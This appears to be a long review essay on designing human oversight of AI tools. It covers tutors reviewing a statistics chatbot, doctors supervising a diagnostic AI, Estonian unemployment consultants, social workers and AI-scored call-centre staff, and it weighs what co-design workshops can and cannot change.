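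A human-like AI does not necessarily lead to worse decisions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave some participants advice from three AIs with faces, names and a conversational tone, and others advice from three plain ones. It found no significant difference in accuracy on any of three tasks. But each human-like condition had only about 30 participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

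Beck and colleagues found that sceptics caught more of the AI's errors than people who viewed it favourably, but also rejected more correct figures. Participants held these attitudes before the study, so the result does not show that presenting the AI as a dancing penguin would make anyone less careful. Keeping the AI plain is a precaution, and tutors lose little by it if they can get company from other tutors.

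### What an interface cannot change

An interface can sort answers, hide marks and show the effects of a correction, if there are any. In the field trial, a conversation filter and a way to share cases with colleagues helped tutors. But the interface could not show them continuing improvements in the AI, because the researchers updated it only once, or give them a standard for the AI's behaviour, because nobody had agreed on one.

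Some improvements require changing the task rather than the software. The university decides which errors matter most, how many answers belong in a batch and whether the tutor may change a mark. Faas and colleagues suggest combining checking with other work if it is dull regardless of how the screen is designed. A tutor who also teaches a class probably gets enough contact with students and colleagues, so she needs social features less than someone who oversees an AI alone all day. Supervisors and training can also provide feedback that the software cannot.

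The employer controls time, targets and pay. Bonuses may not be an easy way to improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, and this did not improve accuracy, though the bonus was £0.75, perhaps too small to matter.

SMART also lists conflict between work and home among the things that make a job hard to tolerate. The twelve considerations leave it out, although some workshop participants would have finished checking in their free time. Two groups drew reminders to stop after a certain time, but a reminder doesn't help a tutor who needs more paid hours to finish her checking. An employer who treats the twelve considerations as a list of software features could build all of them and still give her more work than she can finish in her paid hours.

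### Google, Apple and Microsoft

Faas and colleagues compared their framework with guidelines for designing AI products from Google, Apple and Microsoft Research. They found that the guidelines also cover understanding the AI, autonomy, feedback, and avoiding overload and conflict. Faas and colleagues see three differences.

Google recommends that designers augment stimulating tasks instead of automating them. Faas and colleagues start from a task that is already automated and ask how the remaining work can still be meaningful. They argue that automation may be justified in critical work, for example because it is safer. But grading exams is not obviously such a case. Designers who follow Google's advice would first ask, before applying any of the twelve considerations, whether the tutor should keep the grading and use the AI as a second opinion.

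All three companies suggest reducing role conflict by adapting the AI to what users already do. The workshop participants instead changed the controls so that they themselves would behave differently. This is the more important difference for oversight because an AI grader that adapted to the tutor's habits might come to share her mistakes. The more closely its marks matched hers, the less her agreement would show that the marks were correct. Adapting to the user makes sense for a photo app, where the user's preference is usually the right answer.

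Faas and colleagues say that the companies' guidelines also largely neglect people's need for contact with others. They concede that this need may have been unusually strong in their grading task, so it is unclear whether general guidelines should cover it more fully.

### Can anyone test a consideration?

The advice to "consider how the interface can encourage variety" cannot turn out to be false, because a designer can consider variety, decide against it and still have followed the advice. Two teams could both claim to have considered the overseer's role even if only one of them put accept buttons on the screen, and an employer who wanted only the appearance of oversight could make the same claim.

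Faas and colleagues deliberately left the considerations open because the right balance between them depends on the task and the organisation. The accept button supports their reasoning, since a general ban on it might suit exam grading but would be unlawful for the biometric matches that the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm.

This is a good reason for not issuing rules, but it does not answer the objection. The better answer is that researchers can test the claims behind the considerations. An experiment with two versions of a screen could show whether removing the accept button reduces regrading. Claims about context are also testable if they are precise. For example, Faas and colleagues wonder whether support for timing autonomy matters more in time-sensitive work, and a study could compare the same feature in urgent and non-urgent tasks.

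Hamouche and colleagues use a more definite format, describing high, medium and low levels of each job characteristic when people work with AI. Autonomy in decisions, for example, is high if people can fully override the AI, medium if they choose from a limited set of its options, and low if the AI imposes the decision. Using these descriptions, two assessors could rate the same job and check whether they agree.

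However, some of these descriptions almost rule out a good rating for oversight work. Problem solving is rated high only if "AI does not provide solutions", and information processing only if the AI supplies unprocessed data. A tutor who checks an AI's marks cannot reach the top level on either, however good her job is, so these scales would do little to distinguish good oversight interfaces from bad ones. Hamouche and colleagues had also not yet validated the scales, and were still developing the interviews and observations to do so.

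Faas and colleagues call for studies of how particular considerations in their framework affect overseers' psychological processes and satisfaction. They do not mention measuring how many errors overseers catch, which is what an employer would most need to know before choosing between two screens.

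## Three months of overseeing an AI learning assistant

The workshop participants checked exam marks for twenty minutes, too short a time to show what oversight is like once it becomes routine. For their field study, Faas and colleagues followed the eight tutors of a university statistics course through a three-month lecture period. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant as part of their job. In week 9, the researchers changed the oversight software to see which problems a better interface could solve.

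The tutors were advanced students in computing subjects, and half of them had tutored before. They held weekly tutorials and graded exercises. Each week, the course's 159 students discussed and solved set exercises with a chatbot the course provided. The tutors also had to read these conversations, with the students' names removed, and comment on how the chatbot should have behaved. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week.

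The study used action research, in which researchers try to improve a real situation by planning a change, making it and studying its effects. One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings with the course's teaching assistants and took notes without joining in. In workshops after six and twelve weeks, the tutors wrote down their experiences and worked in groups of four to sort them into affinity diagrams. They also filled in four questionnaires, the first before they knew the oversight task and the last just before the second workshop. None of the researchers helped run the course, so the tutors could complain about it freely.

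### Five conversations a week

Faas and colleagues report 2,493 "interactions" with the assistant but set the tutors' quota in conversations, and they don't say whether an interaction is a whole conversation. It probably is, because 2,493 interactions across 159 students and twelve weeks is about 1.3 per student per week, which fits a course with weekly exercises. If an interaction were a single message and its reply, the average student would have sent little more than one message a week, and the tutors would probably not have complained about long conversations.

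On that reading, eight tutors who each reviewed five conversations a week for twelve weeks would have covered 480 conversations, about 19% of the total, if no two picked the same conversation. Some may have reviewed more than the minimum. To cover every conversation, each tutor would have had to review about 26 a week.

Reading a fifth of the conversations is enough to find patterns if the sample is random. Suppose the assistant makes a serious mistake in one conversation in a hundred, or about 25 in total. A random sample of 480 would almost certainly include at least one of them, but tutors would miss about 20 of the 25. This kind of review can therefore improve the assistant for later students without helping most of the students already misled.

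### The first six weeks

In the first workshop, most tutors described the work as repetitive, and individual tutors called it "tiring", "boring" and "tedious". However, one tutor found it "empowering" to comment on the assistant's misbehaviour, and others liked learning from the students' prompts. Another felt that the work wasn't a tutor's job, because a tutor is there to help students. Over the weeks, the tutors brought up the oversight task less and less in their meetings.

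They complained less about the workload or a lack of freedom. Some found the conversations too long, but on the whole they could manage five a week and largely decide how to go about it. Seven of the eight were bothered that they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

Their doubts were justified. The lecturer wanted to establish how good the tutors' feedback was before letting it change what students saw. Waiting protected the students from bad advice, but it also meant that the tutors' comments had no effect on the assistant for the first two months.

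### Six changes

In week 9, the researchers added five features and revised the assistant's instructions. They based these changes on the first workshop and on the twelve considerations that Faas and colleagues had drawn up earlier.

| Change | How it worked | Meant to make the work more | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Tutors chose conversations by criteria such as length | Stimulating, autonomous, tolerable | Seven of the eight valued the choice, but the work was still repetitive |
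| Peer sharing | Tutors posted a conversation and a comment on a page for all tutors | Relational | Tutors felt more connected to each other |
| Feedback inbox | Tutors received comments on their own feedback | Conducive to mastery | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Tutors marked a conversation to come back to | Autonomous, tolerable | They said little about it, though one used it to collect cases to discuss |
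| Student messaging | Tutors sent a message to a student, who could not reply | Relational | It created little contact but gave tutors a more direct way to intervene |
| Change in the AI's behaviour | Researchers revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback | Stimulating, conducive to mastery | The purpose became clearer, but tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered |

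The filter was one of the two most popular changes, but it is also the most likely to harm oversight. A tutor who picks the most interesting conversations no longer has a random sample. The assistant may give away solutions mainly in short exchanges, where a student pastes in the exercise, takes the answer and leaves. A tutor who filters for long conversations would rarely see this.

The course could keep the filter and still reserve some reviews for random conversations. If each tutor reviewed one random conversation per week, the sample would have about a 62% chance of including at least one of the 25 serious mistakes over the term. With two, the chance would be about 86%, and tutors could still choose the other three for interest.

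Peer sharing was the other favourite. Tutors had already been sending each other anonymised conversations through private channels before the researchers built a page for this. One tutor now used the page for interesting cases and another for "any funny thing or any crazy thing", much like the Board of Shame from the earlier workshops. A third said it helped them understand the assistant.

Some tutors used the features in ways nobody had planned. One saved conversations to discuss them with a teaching assistant or another tutor. Another used student messaging to criticise particular replies by the assistant, because the ordinary form only took comments on a whole conversation. Students may therefore have received criticism meant for the AI.

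Faas and colleagues would now extend the filter and peer sharing, update the inbox and the assistant more often, and drop the other two features. This follows the tutors' wish for fewer features that they use more. However, one of those two, student messaging, was the only way a tutor could correct something for the student whose conversation she had just read. Without it, the course will need another way to reach a student whom the assistant has taught something false.

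### When ratings and interviews disagree

Tutors rated their work on a five-point scale in the questionnaires, and their ratings do not always match what they said in the workshops. Between weeks 5 and 9, mastery ratings went up for only one tutor. After the changes, they went up for all but one, whose rating stayed the same. But in the second workshop, all eight tutors still raised concerns about whether their feedback had an effect.

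The questions explain much of this. The three on mastery cover whether the task shows the tutor how well she is doing, whether teammates give her feedback, and whether she has clear goals. None covers whether she affects the AI, so a tutor who starts getting comments in an inbox can honestly give a higher rating and still suspect that the assistant never changes.

By contrast, relatedness ratings stayed level or fell for seven of the eight tutors, although five valued the new connection to their peers. Faas and colleagues suggest that peer sharing showed the tutors how sociable the task could be and so made them notice what it still lacked. That may be right, but there is a simpler explanation. Only two questions measured relatedness, one about getting to know others and one about whether the results of the work significantly affect other people's lives. The tutors already met every week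 and doubted that their oversight affected anybody, so they could feel part of a community and still give low ratings on both questions. Faas and colleagues have published the questionnaire responses, so other researchers can check which of the two ratings fell.

Tutors called oversight boring but rated it about as stimulating as tutoring. One question behind the stimulation rating is whether the task involves "problems that have no obvious correct answer". Oversight scores well on this question if nobody has told the tutors what a correct answer would be, so a fault in the job can raise its stimulation rating.

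Tolerability ratings fell somewhat over the semester, although tutors complained less about the workload in the second workshop. The fall may have little to do with oversight, because the tutors were students and their own courses got harder towards the end of the semester.

### What eight tutors can show

The mastery ratings are the best sign that the changes had an effect, because they rose only after week 9 and not simply with practice. But all six changes were part of the same new interface, so nobody can tell whether the inbox, the revised assistant or something else raised the ratings. The study also had no comparison group that kept the old interface. The tutors may have given higher ratings because they had seen researchers listen to their complaints and build them new tools.

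The tutors also used the new interface for only about three weeks. They may enjoy a sharing page while it is new but stop using it by the next semester. Faas and colleagues acknowledge the short period and say that eight people are too few for statistical tests, so they treat the ratings as a supplement to the workshops. The workshops also have a weakness, because the researchers who designed the features interpreted the tutors' comments on them.

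The most convincing observations are of things the tutors did without being asked. They shared conversations privately before there was a feature for it, and they gradually stopped mentioning oversight in their meetings. These observations don't depend on how a researcher phrased a question, and they come from a real job with real students, which most experiments on oversight lack.

The study measured how tutors experienced their work, not whether they caught more of the assistant's errors. Faas and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,493 conversations contained a fault, how many faults the tutors missed, or whether the tutors' comments improved after week 9. Choosing her own conversations could make a tutor enjoy the work but find fewer faults. Without an agreed definition of a fault, nobody could have calculated Langer and colleagues' hit rates.

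### Feedback that changes nothing

The researchers had hoped that tutors would feel more effective once they saw the assistant change. They looked for recurring themes in the tutors' feedback and rewrote the assistant's instructions to address them, mainly to keep its explanations of context short and its hints less revealing. At least one tutor noticed the difference. But the assistant did not keep changing in response to later feedback, and tutors still wondered whether anyone used what they wrote.

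Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for a missing connection between the overseer's interventions and the system's behaviour. The software could have displayed a history of improvements, but there was only one to list. A count of submitted comments or an automatic thank-you might have made tutors feel more useful for a while without making them more useful.

The missing connection is a problem for oversight as well as morale. For two months the tutors' findings did not change the assistant. They could have if the lecturer had decided to use them, and that is probably enough for Baum and Laux to count the tutors as overseers. A stricter test is whether the tutors' work reduced any risk to students. By that test, however carefully they read, their oversight in those months was close to nominal.

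Frequent updates are less certain to solve the tutors' problem. Faas and colleagues expect them to improve mastery substantially, as did the tutors, but the study included only one update, so it could not test this. More frequent updates would also give bad feedback more chances to affect students. The lecturer's caution therefore made sense, but it could not last, because nobody can establish the quality of feedback without first deciding what the assistant should do.

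### What ought the assistant to do?

Suppose a student is stuck on an exercise about averages and asks for help. The assistant could ask her a guiding question, show her the first step, or work through a similar example. One tutor might object that the example gives too much away, and another that the question leaves a struggling student with nothing to work with. Both tutors know the statistics but disagree about how much help a student should get.

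The tutors ran into this problem repeatedly. In the first workshop, one said that commenting felt "like giving an opinion". By the second, the same tutor had noticed that they saw a problem in one conversation and "the opposite" in another. A tutor in that position cannot know which of the two judgments to correct. Other tutors asked for a common goal, one of them for the sake of fairness.

One tutor's remarks show how easily an unclear goal can be mistaken for freedom. In the first workshop, the tutor described being free to decide "what goal to pursue", but in the second wanted guidance "so that we are all on the same page". Both comments concern the lack of a clear goal, which Faas and colleagues recorded first under autonomy and then under mastery. An overseer benefits from being free to choose her method, but if she also chooses the goal, her feedback may cancel out a colleague's.

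Combining everyone's feedback does not remove the need to choose. Imagine that the eight tutors rank the three kinds of help. Four put the question first and the worked example last, three rank them the other way round, and one prefers showing the first step. If the lecturer counts first choices, the question wins. If she picks the option that nobody ranks last, showing the first step wins, although only one tutor preferred it. Both rules are reasonable, but they would produce different assistants from the same rankings.

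*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that choosing such a rule is itself a moral decision. So is choosing whose views to include and how to ask for them. In the tutoring course, the researchers made these choices when they rewrote the assistant's instructions. Looking for recurring themes favours frequent complaints from many tutors over a serious problem that one tutor saw once. It also leaves out the students, although one tutor suggested discussing the assistant's goals with them.

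Social choice theory, which studies ways of turning individual preferences into a group decision, can at least make such choices visible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) says that the theory lets designers state precisely which properties they want and prove that certain methods violate them. A lecturer still has to decide which properties to want. The paper also notes that when designers give an AI a written set of principles, someone has to use discretion where the principles conflict. A rule that hints should be short and not reveal the answer would have settled many of the tutors' disagreements, but they would still have had to decide what to do when a student had already failed after three short hints.

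Faas and colleagues therefore describe a second limit, which is that an interface cannot supply the standard by which overseers judge the AI. It can display a standard that somebody has set, show a tutor where she differs from her colleagues, and give them a place to argue about it. Peer sharing and the save function unintentionally provided a little of that place for argument. But the teaching team, or whoever else is responsible for the assistant, has to decide what it should do and take responsibility for that decision. Otherwise, whichever tutor happens to open the conversation ends up deciding.

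This argument is stronger than the evidence for any single feature because it does not depend on how eight people felt in their last three weeks. The contradictory feedback shows that the problem occurred in practice, and rearranging the screen would not help a tutor choose between two defensible hints. But some of the assistant's faults don't require that kind of choice. Any competent tutor can point out a wrong formula, and the course could start acting on those corrections while the debate about hints continues.

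### Contact and privacy

Tutors wanted more contact with students, and two proposed extending the sharing page so that tutors and students could talk directly. But a tutor who oversees a chatbot already reads what students wrote to a machine. Gaube and colleagues mention privacy as a challenge for overseeing conversations about health. Privacy also matters in a statistics course, where a student may prefer to ask a chatbot because she doesn't want a tutor to think she is stupid.

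*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reports that some computer science students found an AI tutor less judgmental and easier to approach than a person. Researchers have long known that fear of looking incompetent keeps students from asking for help. If students learn that human tutors read every question and can write back, some may stop asking basic ones. The tutors would then see fewer of the conversations in which a wrong answer from the AI does the most damage, because the student is least able to recognise it.

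Many people also expect such conversations to stay confidential. In *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?*, Qadir, Attique and colleagues (2026) surveyed 75 engineering students and seven faculty members about a coaching chatbot and found that between 64% and 71% demanded strict confidentiality. The figure might be lower for the tutors' students, because coaching invites more personal disclosures than a statistics exercise does, though students do not always stick to the exercise.

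Faas and colleagues told students at the start that tutors would review conversations, let them opt out when they first logged in or withdraw consent later, and removed names and other identifiers. But the tutors taught some of these students and graded their exercises, so they might still recognise someone from a phrase or an unusual mistake. Peer sharing then makes that conversation visible to all eight tutors. However, tutors were already sharing conversations privately, and a page that the course controls is probably safer than a private chat group.

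One alternative is to show staff less. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes giving instructors a short summary of each session instead of the transcript, so that students can ask for help without feeling watched. This suits an instructor who wants to know where her class is struggling better than it suits an overseer, because a summary could mention that the assistant explained averages but omit that the explanation was wrong. Faas and colleagues consider grouping and summarising conversations to make the work less repetitive, and they also warn that this depends on how accurate the summaries are.

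They also mention letting students choose to share conversations with tutors. A student who asks a tutor about a confusing answer has chosen the contact, and the tutor gets to help someone. But students share only what they notice, and a confident wrong answer may satisfy them. A course could use shared conversations for contact and a random, anonymous sample to find errors. Tutors would then get some of the contact they wanted without reading more about students who never asked for contact.

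### Overseeing in real time, or in advance

The tutors' doubts about their impact come partly from reviewing conversations after they had ended. In real-time oversight, an overseer can see the answer change when she intervenes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of such oversight by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Seventeen expert tutors supervised an AI that helped pupils with mathematics, and a tutor had to approve, edit or replace each of its 3,617 draft messages before the pupil saw it. These tutors were therefore a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

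The tutors approved 74.4% of the drafts unchanged. They most often intervened to adjust the pace, for example because the AI kept questioning a pupil who already had the answer and wanted to leave. They could see immediately that their intervention mattered. They also had a usable instruction, which was to revise each message until they would be happy to send it themselves. Two tutors could still disagree about a hint, but each disagreement affected only one pupil's conversation. The statistics tutors' feedback, by contrast, had to be combined into one set of instructions for everybody, and a course most needs a common standard in that situation.

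The trial also measured learning, which the statistics study did not. After a supervised AI session, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The evidence about errors is weaker. The tutors found only five factual errors, but they checked only the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count would miss any error in a message they had approved unchanged.

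Checking every message takes far more staff time than the statistics course had. Health services sometimes do this anyway. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes one chatbot, Mo, for which a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all responses from another chatbot, Therabot, and contact the patient if one was inappropriate. Therabot is more relevant to the statistics course because it shows that overseers can still help the person affected after a bad answer has gone out.

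Faas and colleagues note that watching a system as it runs is often uneventful, while reading logs is repetitive, and attention can fail in both cases. They expect the lack of contact to matter more for people who oversee AI all day than for tutors who also teach. The eight tutors spent a small part of their week on oversight, so full-time oversight would probably be more isolating than it was for them.

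Anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits before the system acts, might be more varied, because working out a good rule takes more thought than reading another conversation. Faas and colleagues say nobody has yet studied it empirically. It would also make the missing standard harder to overlook, since a tutor writing the rule for hints must decide how much help to allow before any student asks, while one reading logs can leave a vague comment and move on.

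## Co-design in other occupations, and who gets to take part

The graders and tutors who designed their own oversight all worked at a university, and their wishes may have depended on that kind of work. Researchers have also held co-design sessions with doctors, unemployment consultants and social workers. The doctors and consultants, like the graders, wanted to see what the AI's output was based on. The doctors also wanted to edit everything, whereas some graders had asked for software that made editing harder.

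### Doctors and their cockpit

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. After the conversation, the AI writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor reviews both and decides whether to send the message. The researchers call this asynchronous oversight because the doctor can review them at any time after the conversation. The patient gets no advice until the doctor signs off, though, which makes the doctor a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

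The researchers held hour-long video calls with ten outpatient doctors to design the clinician's screen, the "clinician cockpit". Each call began with an interview about how the doctor makes decisions. The doctor then spent 20 minutes silently designing an ideal screen and explained it afterwards.

All ten wanted the AI's findings in the format they already used, a SOAP note, which has separate sections for what the patient reports, measurements, the doctor's assessment and the plan. They also wanted to read the whole conversation and edit every section of the note. The finished cockpit provided all of this. A doctor reviewing one patient's note has less reason to fear having to redo the AI's work than a grader reviewing 82 answers, and the doctor is responsible for the diagnosis.

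The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. Each actor went through the same case three times, once with the AI, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to leave all advice to the overseer. Twenty experienced doctors then reviewed the notes in the cockpit without knowing who had written them, and other doctors rated the results.

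The overseeing doctors approved the AI's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Reviewing a case took them about 40% less time than a full text consultation took doctors in an earlier study. But their edits to the AI's notes improved the diagnosis in only 4 of 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Their edits improved 12 of 60 diagnoses by early-career doctors and 10 of 60 by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Raters judged that the overseeing doctors had not edited the AI's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

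This may be partly because the AI's diagnoses left less to correct. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases by an automated rating, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors. Changing the output of a system that is usually right can easily do more harm than good, as with the hiring manager who reversed every recommendation she flagged. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression towards the mean, the tendency of very good or very bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

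The overseers consistently corrected details that the AI had made up, so they were not simply careless. Some of their edits served purposes that the raters may not have had in mind, such as billing. The overseers also had no training for the task.

In later interviews, seven of the overseers described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for patients, colleagues and billing at once. The screen let them either send the message or request a follow-up visit, and they suggested adding options to call the patient themselves, order tests or send an ambulance. The original ten doctors had little reason to question having only two choices, because the instructions for the design exercise had already limited them to letting the AI share its advice or talking to the patient themselves.

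Unlike the grading workshops, this study measured whether oversight improved the final decision. However, every overseer used the same cockpit, so the results don't show whether the cockpit worked better than a screen designed without doctors.

### Unemployment consultants and social workers

The Estonian unemployment insurance fund has used a tool called OTT since 2020. It predicts how likely a client is to find a job within 180 days and lists the factors behind the prediction. For *Explaining It Your Way* (2024), Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues spent a day with five of the fund's consultants. The consultants decide for themselves what to do with a prediction, so they are more users of OTT than overseers of it. They still need to understand a prediction before they can sensibly reject it.

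The consultants worked in two groups. Each group described a typical colleague and her working day, listed the problems in it, and chose one to solve with a paper prototype. Each then revised its prototype after hearing the other group's feedback. Both groups chose the problem of not knowing how to interpret OTT's output. One consultant would not use the predictions in a meeting with a client because she could not explain the reasons for them.

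Both prototypes let the consultant click on a factor to open a short explanation. For a client in the countryside without a driving licence, the explanation might be that few jobs are within reach, with a suggestion to get a licence. Both groups wanted text rather than charts because they already saw plenty of charts and could copy text into the client's action plan.

Such an explanation might help a consultant catch an error if she knows something that OTT doesn't take into account, such as that the client's brother drives past the factory every morning. It could also make a poor prediction easier to pass on. Nobody tested the prototypes, so it is unclear which would happen more often. The consultants trusted OTT partly because its predictions usually matched their own judgments, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since both could be biased in the same way. At the end of the workshop,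 one consultant expected to use OTT more, although she had been given no new evidence of its accuracy there.

Researchers were slow to ask social workers about such tools. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) found only one study in which researchers had asked child-welfare workers about their concerns and needs. Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Social Service with AI*, later ran two 90-minute workshops with 27 staff at two social service agencies in Southeast Asia. The staff complained most about paperwork, such as rewriting the same case notes in different formats for different readers. The researchers built a prototype on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now well out of date. The prototype turned rough notes into formal reports, assessed a client's risks and strengths, and suggested plans for helping the client.

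Another 24 staff then tried it with anonymised files from their own recent cases. Several were happy to paste its reports straight into their records, while others corrected mistakes, such as a nickname the AI had misunderstood. One social worker without formal training in cognitive behavioural therapy liked that the tool gave them "some idea where to start" on a therapy plan, but without that training it is also hard to tell when a plan is unsuitable.

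Workshop participants had warned that less experienced staff might not recognise a poor suggestion and would adopt it. Yet the main parts of the prototype were a box for notes, a menu of outputs and a button to generate them, none of which helps anyone check the result. The trial sessions collected opinions about the tool but did not count the errors that staff missed.

### What carries over from exam grading

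| Study | Who took part in the design | What they wanted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | 12 people with grading experience | Filters, confidence scores, contact with others, less temptation to regrade | Eight tutors used related features for about three weeks |
| Vedadi and colleagues | 10 doctors | A familiar format, the full conversation, editing of every section | Raters judged diagnoses before and after editing in 60 simulated cases |
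| Weitz and colleagues | 5 unemployment consultants | Explanations on demand, suggestions for clients, a way to give the tool feedback | No test |
| Tan and colleagues | 27 social service staff | Help with reports, assessments and plans | 24 other staff tried a prototype and gave their opinions |

People in three of the four studies wanted to see what the AI's output was based on. The doctors could check a note against the patient's own words, while the consultants wanted the tool's reasons. People also wanted to add what they knew, by editing a note, giving the tool feedback or, for the graders, instructing the AI to evaluate the tests again.

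The graders' wish for company shows up less clearly elsewhere. The consultants described seeing six to eight clients a day, so they may already have had enough company. The questions also differed. The graders were told to make checking more fun, which helps explain why only they came up with a dancing penguin, whereas Google asked doctors for a view that would let them make medical decisions.

Some of the other differences may depend on who makes the decision and who has to explain it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. Doctors, who made the final decision themselves, wanted explanations that helped them verify the AI's suggestion. Bank staff had to tell customers about loan decisions that software had made, so they needed reasons and alternatives they could pass on. People whose work an AI scheduled or directed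 needed ways to inspect and contest its patterns over time.

The Estonian consultants fit two of these descriptions, since they make their own decisions and have to explain them to clients. Each group had only five or six people, so the evidence is thin. Each group also came from a single field, so the differences may have as much to do with medicine and banking as with who decides. Still, a designer who wants to borrow a feature from exam grading could usefully ask both questions first.

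### When the AI scores the worker

AI now evaluates staff in British call centres. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of an agent's calls, but software can score every call. Researchers writing in Social Europe surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. They found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording. The recording typically includes sentiment analysis, software that tries to judge the feeling in a conversation.

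Some agents reported that their scores had dropped for no apparent reason. Managers and developers said the software analysed only the technical content of calls, but many representatives suspected it also reacted to tone or accent, or disadvantaged neurodiverse staff. Agents could not see the criteria. According to the representatives, the scores can affect the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%.

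Here the manager is the overseer. In some call centres an agent can ask a manager to review a bad score, while in others this is difficult. Workers appeared to feel less negative about the software where managers could correct the AI's mistakes and workers could challenge scores more easily. The article gives no figures for this difference. It is also only an association, and employers that allow appeals may treat their staff better in other ways. Less negative feelings don't prove that the scores are more accurate either, particularly as many managers seemed to have little idea how the software worked.

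There is still a good case for letting agents contest their scores. The agent was on the call, so she may know that the customer was already furious about a bill when she picked up. She also has a strong reason to look for mistakes, but she will mostly report the ones that hurt her. If the software scores 30 calls in a thousand too low and another 30 too high, even a perfect appeals process may correct only the first 30. Managers would also need to listen to some random calls.

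Managers and agents would probably design different screens. A manager with 40 staff might ask for a ranking and a short summary of each call, while an agent might ask for the criteria, the recording and a button to appeal. A workshop with only one of these groups could easily leave out what the other needs.

These employers often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, which was too late for any such workshop to matter. By then, the representatives had little scope to influence how the software affected performance management, pay or discipline.

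### Who is missing from the workshop

A group of five consultants or ten doctors can easily miss a need that only a minority of their colleagues have. If one overseer in ten needs larger text, a random group of five has a 59% chance of including nobody with that need, and a random group of 27 has about a 6% chance. Small groups are much better at finding common problems. If half of all overseers have a problem, a random group of five has only about a 3% chance of including nobody with it.

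But organisers rarely choose participants at random. The five Estonian consultants came from one department, and both social service agencies had already expressed interest in adopting generative AI. Such groups may be missing people who do not want the tool at all, and inviting more participants in the same way would not bring them in.

Larger workshops also take many researchers to run. Weitz and colleagues needed five researchers for five participants, because the consultants found it hard to say what they wanted from an explanation and the researchers had to learn how the fund worked. It takes less work to design with a few people and then try the result with others, as Tan and colleagues did.

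The people whom the AI assesses often take no part in co-design. Schmude et al. (2025), in *Better Together*, point out that research on explaining AI does not always include people from marginalised groups, who are the most likely to suffer from AI decisions. None of the four design groups in the table included the students, patients or clients concerned.

The Estonian workshop shows why this can be a problem. The consultants had no strong opinion on whether OTT was fair, and said they trusted its developers. Yet Weitz and colleagues cite research finding that similar tools were more likely to misclassify foreigners and other minorities as being at high risk of staying unemployed. A foreign client with a good job offer but a low score would probably have had a stronger opinion on whether OTT was fair.

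Weitz and colleagues recommend including clients. But joint sessions with consultants might not work, because some clients feel ashamed of being unemployed, and few people freely criticise an official whose help they need. Schmude et al. held two focus groups for people who are subject to decisions by AI systems. Separate sessions like these are a sensible model, provided someone then compares what clients and consultants want.

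### Designing the screen but not the job

Even a well-chosen group may get to decide very little. Faas and colleagues told their graders that the examination regulations required a person to check the AI. The Estonian fund had been using OTT for years before the consultants drew their prototypes. In both cases, participants could improve the screen but could not ask for more staff or reject the system. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), which is about participation in public-sector AI, cites a 2020 paper titled *The Design of Pseudo-Participation*. "Pseudo-participation" is a fitting term for a workshop in which participants cannot change what matters most to them.

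People raise larger objections if they have the chance. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) describes co-design workshops that Brown and colleagues held with people involved in child welfare. The participants were uncomfortable with the algorithms' focus on families' deficits. A filter or a clearer explanation would not have answered that objection. The paper also describes frontline workers who sought a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm they thought was wrong. An override button designed with those workers alone would do little good if the supervisor kept refusing approval.

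Co-design workshops can cover whether to adopt AI. For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), researchers held workshops in which designers of apps and websites discussed whether to use AI in their work, starting with times they had chosen not to. But the researchers recruited people from many sectors, so no single employer had to act on what they said. An employer could run the same exercise with its own staff before signing a contract, and commit in advance to answering their objections in writing.

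### Comfort or accuracy

Co-design may also produce tools that people like but that do not help them catch errors. In Google's test, edits to the AI's notes worsened more diagnoses than they improved, even though a doctor would naturally want to edit every section. The social workers' prototype saved them tedious writing but made it easy to paste in a report without checking it.

This is a reason to test what participants ask for, but not to stop asking them. Engineers working alone might never have thought to leave out the accept button, and the doctors knew they could not judge a diagnosis without reading what the patient had said. Participants can also be more cautious than the objection assumes, as the social service staff were when they worried about their junior colleagues.

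### Participation with bargaining power

Employees can influence staffing, pay or the decision to deploy a system only if the employer has to reach an agreement with them. One way to require this is through a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them within a company. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The law would cover software that scores calls, and probably a grading tool that logs how quickly each tutor works.

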